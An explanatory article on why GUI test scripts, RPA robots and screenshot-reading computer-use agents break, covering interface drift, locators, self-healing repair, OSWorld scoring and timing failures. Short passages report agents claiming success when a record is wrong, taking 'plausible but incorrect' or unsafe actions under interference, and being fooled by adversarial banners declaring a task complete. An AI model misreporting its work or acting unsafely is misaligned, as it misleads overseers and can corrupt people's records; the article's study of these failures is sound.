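# Reliability lessons from UI automation for agents that operate computers through screenshots

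## Test scripts, software robots and agents that work through the screen

User interface (UI) automation is software that operates other software through its screen. It finds a button or field, clicks it, types into it and reads the result off the display, as a person would. Programmers have used it for decades to test their own products. In GUI test automation, scripts operate a program's graphical user interface to check that the program works. Offices later adopted the same techniques for fixed clerical routines, such as copying invoices from an inbox into an accounting system, under the name robotic process automation (RPA). Since 2024, AI companies have also offered computer-use agents, AI models that try to carry out an instruction by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The agents covered here mostly read screenshots, which are images of what the monitor shows.

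Owners of test scripts and RPA robots know well how these tools break and have had years to document it, while agents have only about two years of history. Because agents work through the same kind of interface, the older tools' failures are an obvious place to look for problems agents might have. It is unclear how far the comparison holds, since a test script usually runs against a copy of a program filled with made-up data, where a failure provides useful information, while an RPA robot or an agent often changes real records.

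### Why software goes through the screen at all

Programs usually instruct one another through an application programming interface (API), a documented set of requests that the receiving program accepts. To change a patient's phone number through an API, a script sends the record number, the name of the field and the new value. The reply includes a code for success or for a particular kind of failure, such as "no such patient". The vendor gives the API a version number, and careful vendors announce changes in advance and keep the old version running for a while.

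A screen comes with none of that. The vendor can move the Save button in a Tuesday update without telling anyone, since a human user will find it again in a second or two. A form layout rarely has a version number that a script could check before starting. Errors appear as a sentence in a box, a red outline around a field, or sometimes not at all. Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel (2024), in *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation*, interviewed six consultants who install RPA, and one of them drew much the same contrast: a changed user interface means a correction to the robot's code, whereas a system-level interface "does not change and is the more stable approach". (APIs do change, of course. They mostly change with notice.)

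People work through the screen anyway because they often have no better option. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical case of old systems in healthcare, public administration and accounting. These systems offer few programmable interfaces, staff reach them through a remote desktop, and replacing them would be costly and risky. Newer software can be just as closed to other programs. Microsoft's Office for the web draws much of its interface as a picture, so a script cannot read a spreadsheet's cells from the page's source code. Sometimes the obstacle is permission. A clinic's billing office may have a login for an insurer's portal but no standing to ask the insurer for any other access.

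Few people defend working through the screen as a first choice. NHS England's *Understanding RPA*, guidance for the English health service, treats screen scraping (reading data off another program's display) as a temporary measure for systems where an API is missing or too expensive. It calls the technique fragile and recommends replacing it with a properly secured API as soon as one exists. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, reports testing AI models on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, once through a browser and once with tools for running code on the files. The top models scored two to three points higher with code, and an attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code, compared with $2.90 through the browser.

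### From recorded scripts to agents

Early GUI test tools recorded a tester's mouse positions and keystrokes and replayed them exactly. If the window had moved, the stored click missed its target. Later tools instead found screen elements by their properties, such as a label or a place in the page's structure. Selenium, which dates from 2004 and drives web browsers, is the best-known of these. Testers call the rule for finding an element a locator.

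In 2009 Tom Yeh, Tsung-Hsiang Chang and Robert Miller at MIT published Sikuli, which used pictures as locators. The script's writer pasted in a small image of the button, and Sikuli searched the screen for a region that looked like it. This worked on anything visible, including a remote desktop that sends only an image. Sikuli is the closest ancestor of today's screenshot-reading agents, although a person still chose every picture and the order of the steps.

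Robotic process automation (RPA) moved these methods from the test lab into production. The British firm Blue Prism, founded in 2001, helped to popularise the name in the early 2010s. An RPA "robot" is a program with its own username and password. Coordination software starts it, and it logs in, works through the screens by fixed rules and delivers an output. NHS England recommends RPA for high-volume work with clear rules, few exceptions and little change in the underlying systems, and says robots cannot handle applications whose interface continually changes. It also says that robots will never mis-key if the data and the rules are right, but warns that a robot with an error in its logic will repeat the error indefinitely.

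RPA users distinguish attended from unattended robots. A member of staff starts an attended robot for part of a job, such as linking a patient's appointment with the pathology results, and then carries on with the rest. An unattended robot starts on a schedule or after some event and runs in the background, for example to send appointment reminders or compile the waiting-list report. When an attended robot goes wrong, someone who knows the case is probably at the screen, whereas a patient may be the first to notice an unattended robot's mistake.

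Agents arrived in October 2024, when Anthropic offered "computer use" to developers as a test feature. Furze, a consultant on AI in education, recalls in *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026) that the original demonstration ran inside a virtual computer with a few applications. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, and Furze credits that release with the term "computer-using agent". By September 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were out, agents were working directly on people's own machines. The big change from RPA is that the user states a goal in ordinary language and the model works out the clicks as it goes, instead of following steps someone has written down.

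### One phone number, changed twice

One of the 28 test tasks in *LegacyWorld* is "Update Patient Phone", in a dental practice program named DSWin. Suppose the patient in record 4471 has a new mobile number. A script for such a program might run as follows, with each step's weak point noted beside it.

1. Log in and open the patient search. An unexpected window, such as an update notice, may cover it.
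2. Find the search box with a locator, type 4471 and press Enter. The locator may match nothing, or may match a different box.
3. Wait a fixed number of seconds, or until a list of results appears. The wait may end too early.
4. Open the first result. The first row may belong to someone else.
5. Click the phone field, clear it and type the new number. The program may reject or reformat what the script typed.
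6. Click Save and write "completed" to the log. That line records that the script reached its end, and the database may still hold the old number.

A developer decided all six steps in advance, perhaps years earlier. If the name at the top of the record is the wrong patient's, the script continues unless the developer included a check for it.

An agent starts from one sentence: change the phone number of patient 4471 to the new one. From there it works in a loop.

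1. A harness, the program that connects the model to the computer, takes a screenshot and passes it to the model.
2. The model generates some reasoning, for instance that the patient search is open and the search box is at the top left.
3. The model outputs an action with coordinates, such as a click 212 pixels from the left edge and 96 from the top.
4. The harness delivers the click to the operating system.
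5. The harness takes a new screenshot, and the loop begins again.

The model takes further turns of the loop to type the record number, open the record and save the change, then reports that the work is complete. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a small spreadsheet that lacks one total. The model clicks at (210, 237) to select cell C5, types 200, presses Enter and calls a tool that ends the task. A separate grading program that uses no AI then opens the saved file and checks that C5 holds 200 and that the other cells have not changed.

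The agent shares only some of the script's weak points. The model may misread a digit in the screenshot. It may misclick by choosing the right button but giving coordinates just outside it. The screen may change during the observation-to-action gap, the time between the screenshot and the click. The model may choose the wrong patient because the names are similar, or report success when the record is wrong. It may also take a different route when given the same instruction again, which makes a single successful demonstration hard to interpret.

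In practice, agents often follow the five-step loop loosely. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab ran agents on long computer tasks. They paused for three seconds after every action to give slow screens some time to update. They also let some models issue several actions before looking at the screen again. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 482 tool calls per task in 103 turns, so it commonly took several actions after a single look at the screen.

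For the phone task, Reintjes and colleagues copy the database before and after the run, compare the two copies, and accept only the intended change. They do not rely on the agent's closing message.

### Where agents stand in late 2026

OSWorld has been the standard benchmark. XLANG Lab released it in April 2024 and revised it in July 2025 (XLANG Lab, *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts 369 tasks, and a typical one takes a person about two minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an early agent, completed 14.9% of the tasks from screenshots alone, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*. In mid-2026, R&D World (2026) listed 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 on the revised version. People completed 72.36% of the original tasks, so agents have at least caught up with people on short tasks.

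OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, is a much harder test. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must read a policy document, collect receipts from email and charges from a bank site, and file an expense claim, while dealing with a new message that arrives halfway through. The best agent in June, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. By late August the headline score was 73%, which looks like very rapid progress.

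Most of that jump comes from a change in the scoring rule. Tasks average about 27 checkpoints. The strict (or binary) score, which the research group Epoch AI charts, is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average credit per task. A run that passes 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints scores 74% under the partial rule and zero under the strict rule. The June figure of 20.6% was strict. The August figure, for the company Simular's agent Sai, was partial, but Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported it as a success rate and reasoned that about three-quarters of such tasks could run without human intervention. The leaderboard at Steel.dev lists Sai's strict score as 28.25%. The best published partial score therefore rose from 54.8% to 73.0%, while Sai's strict score was less than eight points above June's best strict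 score.

Anthropic's wording may have added to the confusion. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 70.57% as a "first-attempt success rate", though Steel.dev lists the number as a partial score. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported both measures and replaced the July figure. The table also includes results from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard maintained by Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the benchmark, and from the launch of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

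| Agent | Who ran the test | Partial | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab, June | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Sai | Simular, August | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, September | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, September | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, best listed run | Snorkel AI | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline tasks only | 72.6% | none listed |
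| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, offline tasks only | 69.2% | none listed |

The best strict score has roughly doubled since June, to a little over 40%. Some of that rise may be due to changes in the test. XLANG Lab revised the tasks and the grading in August, and Anthropic applied further fixes before its September runs and warns against comparing those runs with results on earlier releases. Snorkel AI also lists a second entry for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, with a strict score of 31.4%, and doesn't explain the 13-point gap. Differences of a few points between rows probably mean very little.

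Speed has improved along with the scores. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that GPT-6 Astra often works "at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). In OpenAI's own simulation, the model takes roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with a human median of 1.6 hours, though the 40 minutes include attempts that did not finish the task.

The newest models are harder to compare. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements, but in early December neither leaderboard had an OSWorld 2.0 score for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam, another set of long professional tasks. These scores are weak evidence about work through the screen, because only 34% of the benchmark's public tasks name graphical software as the main tool.

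OSWorld 2.0 has a milder form of the same problem, since its agents may also write code and edit files directly. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort that way. They also concluded that the June models rarely failed at basic clicking. The models lost track of stated constraints, missed information that arrived during the task and skipped checks at the end. None of the models in that analysis completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

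The office test from Artificial Analysis isolates screen use better because the model gets only screenshots, with no text from inside the document and no access to the files. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. Five of the models, including Opus 5.5 and Terra, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Among the seven models whose errors the firm examined, misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of the points lost.

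## Interface drift: when the screen no longer matches what the automation expects

Interface drift is a change in a program's screens that leaves its function intact but breaks an automation's assumptions about them. A script written for the old screen may then stop or click the wrong thing. Real programs change in this way, but benchmarks such as OSWorld and the Artificial Analysis office test show every agent the same screens on every run.

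A change in the task or a fault in the program can look much like drift. Suppose the script that changes patient 4471's phone number stops working at the Save step. If the vendor has moved or renamed the Save button, that is drift, and the script's owner has to fix the script. If the clinic now requires staff to tick a consent box before saving, the task has changed, and somebody has to decide whether the script may tick that box. If the button hasn't moved or changed its name but no longer saves anything, the program has a fault, and somebody has to report it to the vendor.

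*Erratum* (2021), a paper on repairing locators, uses "failure" for a test that exposes a real fault and "breakage" for a test that no longer fits the program, for instance because a button it clicks is gone. The log doesn't always show which one occurred. A script reports the same "element not found" error whether the vendor renamed the Save button or now hides it until someone ticks the consent box.

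### Four locators and one banner

Whether a script survives drift depends largely on its locators. A coordinate locator stores a position in pixels. An image template stores a small picture of the target, as in Sikuli. A structural path stores directions through the page's source code, such as "the second button in the second block of the page". A visible-label locator stores the text shown on the button.

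Suppose a page has a header with no buttons and, below it, a form. The form's Delete button is 352 pixels from the top of the window, and its Save button is directly underneath, at 400 pixels. The vendor then adds a maintenance banner with a Dismiss button. The banner pushes both form buttons down by 48 pixels, so Save is now at 448 and Delete is at 400, where Save used to be.

| Locator | Rule in the script | Result after the banner |
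|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | Click 640 pixels across, 400 down | Clicks Delete |
| Image template | Click the region that looks like this picture of Save | Clicks Save |
| Structural path, banner above the header | Click the second button in the page's second block | Finds no button there and halts |
| Structural path, banner inside the form | The same rule | Clicks Delete |
| Visible label | Click the button whose text is "Save" | Clicks Save |

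The structural path has two rows because its result depends on where the vendor's developer put the banner in the page's structure, which isn't visible on the screen. If the banner is in a new block at the top of the page, the second block is now the header, which has no buttons, so the script halts. If the banner is inside the form, Dismiss becomes the form's first button and Delete the second, so the script clicks Delete. That may open an "Are you sure?" box. If the script's next step is to press Enter to close the usual "Record saved" message, it would then confirm the deletion.

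Image templates and labels survive this banner but have other weaknesses. A dark theme or a different zoom level changes how Save looks, and the image search may find nothing. If the matching threshold is loose, the search may match Delete instead, which has the same size and shape and differs only in a few letters. A label locator halts if the vendor renames the button "Submit". If it accepts partial matches and the banner begins "Save the date", it can also match the banner. Selenium by default takes the first match in the page's code, so it would click the banner and leave the phone number unsaved.

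*Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (2025) describes the same kind of mix-up after a real website redesign. A structural path that had led to a button for phoning the company now led to a "Support" button. Because the locator still found an element, the test broke only later, after the run had left its intended route, and a developer had to work backwards to find the cause. Ricca, Leotta and colleagues had already warned in *Web Testware Evolution* (2013) that locators "may fail or may behave incorrectly" as a page changes. When a robot edits real records, a failed locator is usually better than one that behaves incorrectly.

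### How often scripts break

Zhang, Yao and colleagues measured breakage on live websites in *Who's to Blame?* (2025). They started with Mind2Web, which contains a record of each click and saved copies of the pages from 2,350 tasks that people had carried out on 137 popular websites by mid-2023. They turned the records into Selenium scripts and kept the longest one for each of 120 websites.

They built the scripts with some care. For each element, their generator listed up to ten kinds of locator and chose the one that testers generally consider most stable. The order of preference ran from a unique identifier in the page's code down to the element's absolute position in the page structure. The scripts also waited for elements to become clickable and dismissed cookie notices.

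When the researchers ran the scripts on the current websites in late 2024, all 120 failed. Drift may not explain every failure. The 2023 versions of the websites were gone, so none of the scripts had been shown to work before, and a few may never have worked. The causes also overlapped, and some were not drift. Poor or outdated locators contributed to 99 of the failures and incidental interface changes to 69. But 42 scripts contained outdated inputs, such as a fixed date, and 30 no longer matched the website's sequence of steps, which is closer to a changed task.

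The second half of the study is better evidence. The researchers repaired every script until it passed at least twice, waited about six months, and ran all 120 again. Only 22 passed. They traced 50 of the 98 new breakages to incidental interface changes and 24 to locators, so drift accounts for about three quarters of them. Another 12 scripts no longer matched the website's workflow, and 5 had outdated inputs.

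If the scripts broke at a steady rate, half of them would have failed within about two and a half months. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that put the half-life of test cases at 5 to 12 months. They chose the longest script for each website, which probably explains part of the difference, since a long script has more places to break. They also found that the incidental changes sometimes removed or altered identifiers that testers consider dependable, including attributes that developers add specifically for testing.

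Older studies agree that locators are the main weak point. *Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella, 2016) found 1,065 separate breakages in recorded tests across 453 versions of popular web applications, or a little over two per version. *Erratum* cites an earlier finding that 74% of web tests that break do so because a locator fails to find its element. These counts cover scripts that work from a page's source code, so they don't measure how often image-based scripts break. Image-based scripts depend on fonts, colours and scale instead.

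Evidence about RPA robots is mostly testimony, such as warnings from NHS England and from one of the consultants Kraus and colleagues interviewed. Neither source gives a rate.

The website study may be a reasonable guide to how reliable some robots are. A company that tests its own product can ask its developers to leave certain identifiers alone, or at least to warn the testers. Zhang and colleagues had no such arrangement with any of the 120 websites. A clinic whose robot files claims through an insurer's portal is in the same position, and an 18% survival rate over six months might be closer to its experience than an in-house test team's results. Robots that work in old office systems presumably break less often, because those systems change less.

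### Self-healing locators

Repairs on this scale take a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting aside 15 to 20% of all testing effort for maintenance, and they note that many organisations eventually abandon their scripts and write new ones. Researchers have therefore built tools that repair locators automatically. Locators repaired this way are often called self-healing locators.

Tools usually store a description of the target as well as a single rule for finding it. When the rule fails, the tool scores every element on the new page by its similarity to the description and picks the highest. An early tool, WATER, compares six properties, including the element's structural path, its coordinates and whether it is visible and clickable. It gives partial credit for a similar path, but the other properties must match exactly to count. *Similarity-based web element localization for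 robust test automation* (2022) reports that COLOR, a later tool that also uses text and images, ranks the correct locator with 77 to 93% accuracy.

The remaining cases are the hazardous ones. In the example of the banner inside the form, if the vendor also renames Save to "Submit" in the same update, the script's label locator finds nothing and a simple self-healing tool takes over. The tool has stored five facts about the old Save button: it was a button, it was visible, it was 400 pixels down, it was the second button in the form, and its text was "Save". Submit matches only the first two, because its position, rank and text have changed, while Delete now matches the first four. The tool therefore picks Delete, and the script deletes a record when it would otherwise have halted.

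Real tools use better weightings than this, and text would normally count for a lot, but they will still pick some wrong elements. If a tool with COLOR's accuracy always acted on its top-ranked candidate, it would repair 77 to 93 of every 100 broken locators correctly and send the script to the wrong element for the rest. Without the tool, the script stops when a locator finds nothing. A wrong repair in a test suite wastes a developer's time or lets a fault through, but in a robot with write access it can change someone's data, possibly without anyone noticing.

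Language models have made automatic repair much more capable, but they have not removed this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model the 98 scripts that had broken for the second time, along with the error messages, a marked-up screenshot and the line of code that had failed. The model proposed up to five fixes for each script, and the researchers counted a repair as successful if at least one fix got the script past the step where it had stopped. By that standard, o3 repaired 81 of the 98 scripts, including 46 of the 50 that incidental interface changes had broken. However, a fix that clicks the wrong button could also count as a success, and outside an experiment someone still has to choose among the proposed fixes.

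The same stored descriptions can also help detect when a locator has found the wrong element. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* suggests using a similarity tool called Similo to check an element that a locator has already found. For the phone button, Similo might rate another element on the new page as more similar to the old target than "Support" is. The script's owner could then have it stop whenever the locator and the description point to different elements.

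Combining several locators offers a similar safeguard. Leotta, Stocco and colleagues (2015) tested this on six web applications in *Using Multi-Locators to Increase the Robustness of Web Test Cases*. The combination had about 30% fewer broken locators than the best single kind and added 2 to 3% to the running time. For a robot that edits records, disagreements between locators may be as useful as the extra successes, because each one is a reason to stop before a click that can't be undone.

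*A Systematic Literature Review of Test Breakage Prevention and Repair Techniques* (2019) found that most repair techniques for web tests fix locators but neglect changes in pop-up boxes, page reloads and expired sessions.

### Agents on a changed screen

An agent that works from screenshots stores no locator for the Save button. It looks for the button afresh each time, so in the banner example it should find Save at 448 pixels and click there. (If the banner appears after the screenshot but before the click, the agent has the coordinate script's problem after all.)

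In *PLOVER*, a paper about a system that lets users inspect and edit an agent's plan, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) contrast agents' flexibility with the fixed selectors and pixel anchors of RPA. They also warn that agents may pursue "plausible but incorrect actions" without the user realising. This suggests that agents will survive drift more often than scripts do, but halt less often when they go wrong. The experiments so far support the first expectation reasonably well, but bear on the second only indirectly.

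Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested mild cosmetic changes on OSWorld using two altered versions of its standard Linux desktop. One moved the dock, the strip of program icons, from the left edge to the bottom, doubled the size of the cursor, replaced the icon set and changed the time zone from Los Angeles to Tokyo. The other put the dock on the right, shrank the cursor, used a third icon set and a new wallpaper, and set the clock to London time. They then compared three runs on the standard desktop with one run on each of the three desktops. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved in all three runs.

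| Model | Standard desktop only | One standard, two altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. The number of tasks it solved every time fell by 20. Kimi barely changed, but it already failed so often on the unaltered desktop that it had less room to drop. Single-run success rates moved by less than three points for all three models. By comparison, a script that clicked dock icons by coordinate would have missed them on both altered desktops.

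The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. One of the three runs in the mixed set used the standard desktop, so altering all three might have produced a larger drop. It is also odd to call the time zone cosmetic, since it changes the clock and possibly other times and dates on the screen. The researchers state, however, that none of the changes affects whether a task's result is correct.

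Larger interface changes have produced much larger swings in success rates, at least in older models. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six simple applications, including a calendar, a messenger and a map, whose appearance and content can be changed through a settings file. The researchers ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 easy tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. On the task of sending a message, Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate ranged from 20% to 75% depending on the version of the application, and GPT-4o's ranged from zero to 42%. Averaged over all its tasks, the success rate of a small model, Kimi-VL-3B, ranged from 4% to 63%.

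Two of the variants, German text and adversarial descriptions such as a banner stating that the task is complete, are not strictly drift in the sense used here. Those two hurt the small Kimi model most. A dark theme is a purer example of drift. It lowered the success rate of UI-TARS, an agent that works only from screenshots, and nearly doubled the number of times it got stuck repeating the same actions. Other agents did not show this pattern. UI-TARS generally did better at higher screen resolutions, but with the dark theme a high resolution made it considerably worse. An owner who tunes an agent's settings on one version of a program therefore can't assume that they will suit the next.

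#### Single clicks

In a long task, it is hard to tell whether an agent misread the screen or made a bad plan. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing one click at a time. It tested three related models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 390 web screenshots. Each screenshot came with an instruction, and the test checked whether the model's predicted click landed on the target. The researchers then changed the page and repeated the test.

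Reducing the browser's zoom to 70% lowered accuracy by roughly 3 to 8 points. Restyling the page and shuffling its buttons hardly changed the average, but many individual results changed in both directions. In 1,560 comparisons for the model GTA1, the restyling turned 126 correct clicks into misses and 118 misses into correct clicks. Some of these reversals might be ordinary run-to-run variation. Still, a clinic that depends on one particular click doesn't benefit when a different click starts to work on another page.

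Accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points when instructions described the target by its position, such as "click the button above X", even before any change to the page. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely more on an element's shape, colour and usual position than on what it does. Such a model might confuse a spreadsheet's formula bar with the browser's search bar, because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. It might also click a Delete button that appears where Save normally is.

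#### Old and new versions of the same website

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) came closest to simulating years of drift. It used an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built with six interfaces modelled on different eras of web design. The tasks and underlying data stayed the same. People scored 97.1% on every version.

The small open models in the study did poorly, and some were very sensitive to the interface version. When Qwen-3 VL 8B received screenshots with numbered marks on the clickable elements, its success rate ranged from 2.6% on one version to 21.4% on another, a spread of 18.8 points. When it received the page's text or code instead, the spread was only 7 to 8 points. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents relying on vision are more vulnerable to redesigns. The evidence for this is limited, because another model, Gemma-3 12B, had a spread of about 7 points with both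 marked screenshots and page code. The Qwen models almost never succeeded with unmarked screenshots, so those scores can't be used to measure the effect of the version.

Their training experiment may matter more. They trained a text-based model, Qwen-3 4B, only on the oldest version of the sites. Its success rate fell steadily from 23.0% on that version to 9.7% on the fifth, where the same model without this training scored 18.8%. Training on a single version had made the agent brittle in much the way a script is. Training on five versions worked much better, and the model succeeded 29.7% of the time on a sixth version it had not seen.

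Wang and colleagues had less success training a model on artificially altered pages. None of their training mixtures improved accuracy on average. They used a lighter training method and a single-click task, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

#### Newer models, and the kind of error they make

Most of these agents are weak by the standards of late 2026. The newest models in a published robustness test appear to be Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran inside seven agent programs in *RealGUINoise*. They added 42 kinds of everyday interference to 207 web and phone tasks, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Of the categories they tested, visual interference, the nearest to drift, did the least harm, lowering success by 16.0% relative to the clean tasks. Misleading or contradictory content lowered it by 26.7%,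 and delays and interruptions lowered it by 35.3%.

Visual interference generally affected agents that choose screen coordinates less than several of the agents that pick elements from the page's structure. Wu and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because their seven agents differ in many other ways. It also seems at odds with the Qwen result in *TimeWarp*.

The study also recorded whether agents did harm during their tasks. Annotators listed unsafe actions and consequences for each task in advance, and GPT-5.5 judged the recorded runs against those lists. For Anthropic's computer-use agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, the share of runs free of such actions fell from 98.6% on clean screens to 78.6% with interference. This is the best available evidence, though weak, that an agent facing interference tends to do something wrong where a script might stop. The interference included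 traps such as fake search bars and tiny close buttons, and Wu and colleagues don't separate the safety results by type of interference. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, which may well cope better.

A test that changes one control and nothing else would settle the matter. Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built one in *WebPageBench*. Their mock websites can display the same booking task with, for example, a pop-up calendar or a plain field where the agent must type the date. The instruction and success conditions stay identical, so any difference in the success rate comes from the control. They made 87 such variants of 25 original tasks, but their published results do not yet separate the variants from the originals.

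*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) advises designers to keep equivalent controls in stable positions with consistent labels, because agents often struggle when these change. People also rearrange their own screens. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that existing robustness studies concentrate on artificial or temporary changes, while real users' screens differ in lasting ways because of their own records and habits. Two receptionists at the same clinic may see different versions of the same program, and an agent that works at one desk may not have been tested on a screen like the other's.

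## Timing: acting on a screen that has already changed

In a timing failure, the automation takes an action that would have been correct a little earlier or later. It may act before the page has finished loading, or it may act on an outdated view because the page has changed since the automation last checked the screen. Waiting longer usually fixes the first problem but makes the second more likely, because the screen has more time to change between the check and the click.

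Suppose the script that updates phone numbers has just finished with patient 4470, whose row is still on the search screen. The script types 4471, presses Enter and waits two seconds. The new result usually appears within one second, but on a busy morning it takes three, so the script opens patient 4470's row and saves patient 4471's number there. An agent could also open the wrong record by acting on an outdated screenshot. It takes a screenshot with patient 4471 in the first row and spends six seconds working out where to click. If the program refreshes the list during that time and puts someone else at the top, the click opens that person's record.

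### Waiting problems in interface tests

Programmers know early actions mainly as a cause of flaky tests, which both pass and fail on the same code. For *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (2021), Romano, Song and colleagues collected 235 flaky interface tests from 62 web and Android projects. They searched developers' change notes and issue reports for words such as "flaky" and "intermittent", then worked out each cause by hand. They traced 105 of the tests to waiting problems, though their category counts add up to 106 (45.1%). Waiting problems accounted for 52.0% of the flaky tests in the web projects and 32.5% in the Android projects.

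In 61 of these tests, the script tried to use part of a page before the browser or phone had drawn it. Another 26 depended on the timing of an animation, and 19 used data or images that were still loading over the network. One test for the database InfluxDB created a label and then requested the list of labels. Sometimes the list came back empty because the server hadn't stored the new label yet. A test for JHipster, a tool that generates web applications, waited until a button was displayed and then clicked it. The click sometimes failed because the dimmed background of a dialog box still covered the button.

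*An empirical study of async wait flakiness in front-end testing* (2022) covers only waiting problems. Pei, Habchi and colleagues found 62 web tests that failed intermittently when rerun, and sorted them by the kind of wait at the line that developers later repaired. The wait was for a fixed time in 38 tests and depended on a page element in 24.

A longer wait is clearly a popular repair, but it is less clear that short waits are the most common cause of failure. A follow-up study, *Non-Flaky and Nearly-Optimal Time-based Treatment of Asynchronous Wait Web Tests* (Pei, Sohn and colleagues, 2024), examined 49 tests and found that 36 failed at a step involving a page element and only 13 at a fixed wait. It recorded repairs separately from causes, and developers had repaired 31 of the 49 tests (63%) by adding or lengthening a wait, including 18 with an element-related cause. The earlier study's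 38 out of 62 (61%) is a similar share, but that study defined its categories partly by the repair, which probably explains why the two seem to disagree about causes.

These samples contain only failures that a developer noticed. Developers usually notice them in a test suite because a script that acts too early typically looks for something that isn't there yet and stops with an error. None of the studies includes cases like patient 4470, where the early action hits something else and the run continues.

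### Fixed sleeps and conditional waits

A fixed sleep pauses the script for a set time, whatever is happening on the screen. A conditional wait, called an explicit wait in Selenium, checks the page repeatedly and lets the script continue as soon as a condition holds, for example that the Save button is clickable. If a time limit runs out first, the script stops with an error. Selenium also has an implicit wait, which applies to the whole script but checks only whether an element exists.

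The time limit on a conditional wait can be generous because the wait ends as soon as the page is ready, as Olianas, Leotta and Ricca (2022) explain in *SleepReplaceR*. If a page is ready after 0.8 seconds, a conditional wait with a 30-second limit takes about 0.8 seconds, while a 30-second sleep takes the full 30. Their tool replaced 81 to 100% of the sleeps in four test suites with conditional waits, which cut the running time by 13 to 71%. *WEFix* (2024) describes a tool that adds waits to tests that are already flaky. On 122 such tests from seven projects, its repairs were 98% correct, and it reduced the time overhead from 3.7 times to 1.25 times.

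Many developers lengthen the sleep. In the follow-up by Pei and colleagues, the average wait rose from 466 milliseconds in the flaky versions to 1,282 in the repaired ones. Romano and colleagues describe a test for the web framework Next.js that broke a page on purpose, slept for three seconds and checked for the error message. Three seconds weren't always enough on a heavily loaded test machine, so the developers changed the sleep to ten. Romano and colleagues point out that the longer sleep makes the failure less likely but doesn't fix its root cause.

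A longer sleep can even make the fault harder to find. Suppose the clinic's patient search takes less than two seconds 95% of the time, two to ten seconds 4.5% of the time, and more than ten seconds 0.5% of the time. A robot that updates 200 records a night with a two-second sleep will act too early about ten times, and someone will probably investigate. With a ten-second sleep, it will act too early about once a night, which is rare enough to be mistaken for chance. A developer who tries to reproduce the failure will usually see the script work. The longer sleep also adds almost 27 minutes to the night's run, and if the server slows down next year, the failures will become more frequent again.

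Sometimes a script contains a wait that does nothing. A test for Gestalt, Pinterest's library of interface components, included a 200-millisecond pause, but the developer had left out the keyword that makes JavaScript wait for the pause to end, so the test continued without pausing.

Conditional waits also fail if the condition is wrong. In the patient example, the condition "a list of results appears" is met immediately because the list from the previous search is still there. The script needs to wait until the first row shows 4471, and to write that condition, the developer has to know something about what the finished page should contain. Pei and colleagues suspect that developers often choose a longer wait because they find it hard to identify the right element to wait for.

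Not every sample shows this preference. Pei, Sohn and Papadakis (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Web Flaky Tests*, looked at 123 flaky tests in 49 web projects, focusing on how tests interact with page elements. Developers mostly repaired the tests by synchronising them with the page's elements (50.4%) or handling the completion of a particular event (38.2%).

### Agents that look too early

Most agents still rely on a fixed sleep, a set pause between each action and the next screenshot. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement in benchmarks such as OSWorld. OSWorld 2.0, for example, pauses for three seconds. If the page takes longer to load, the model works from a screenshot of a half-loaded page.

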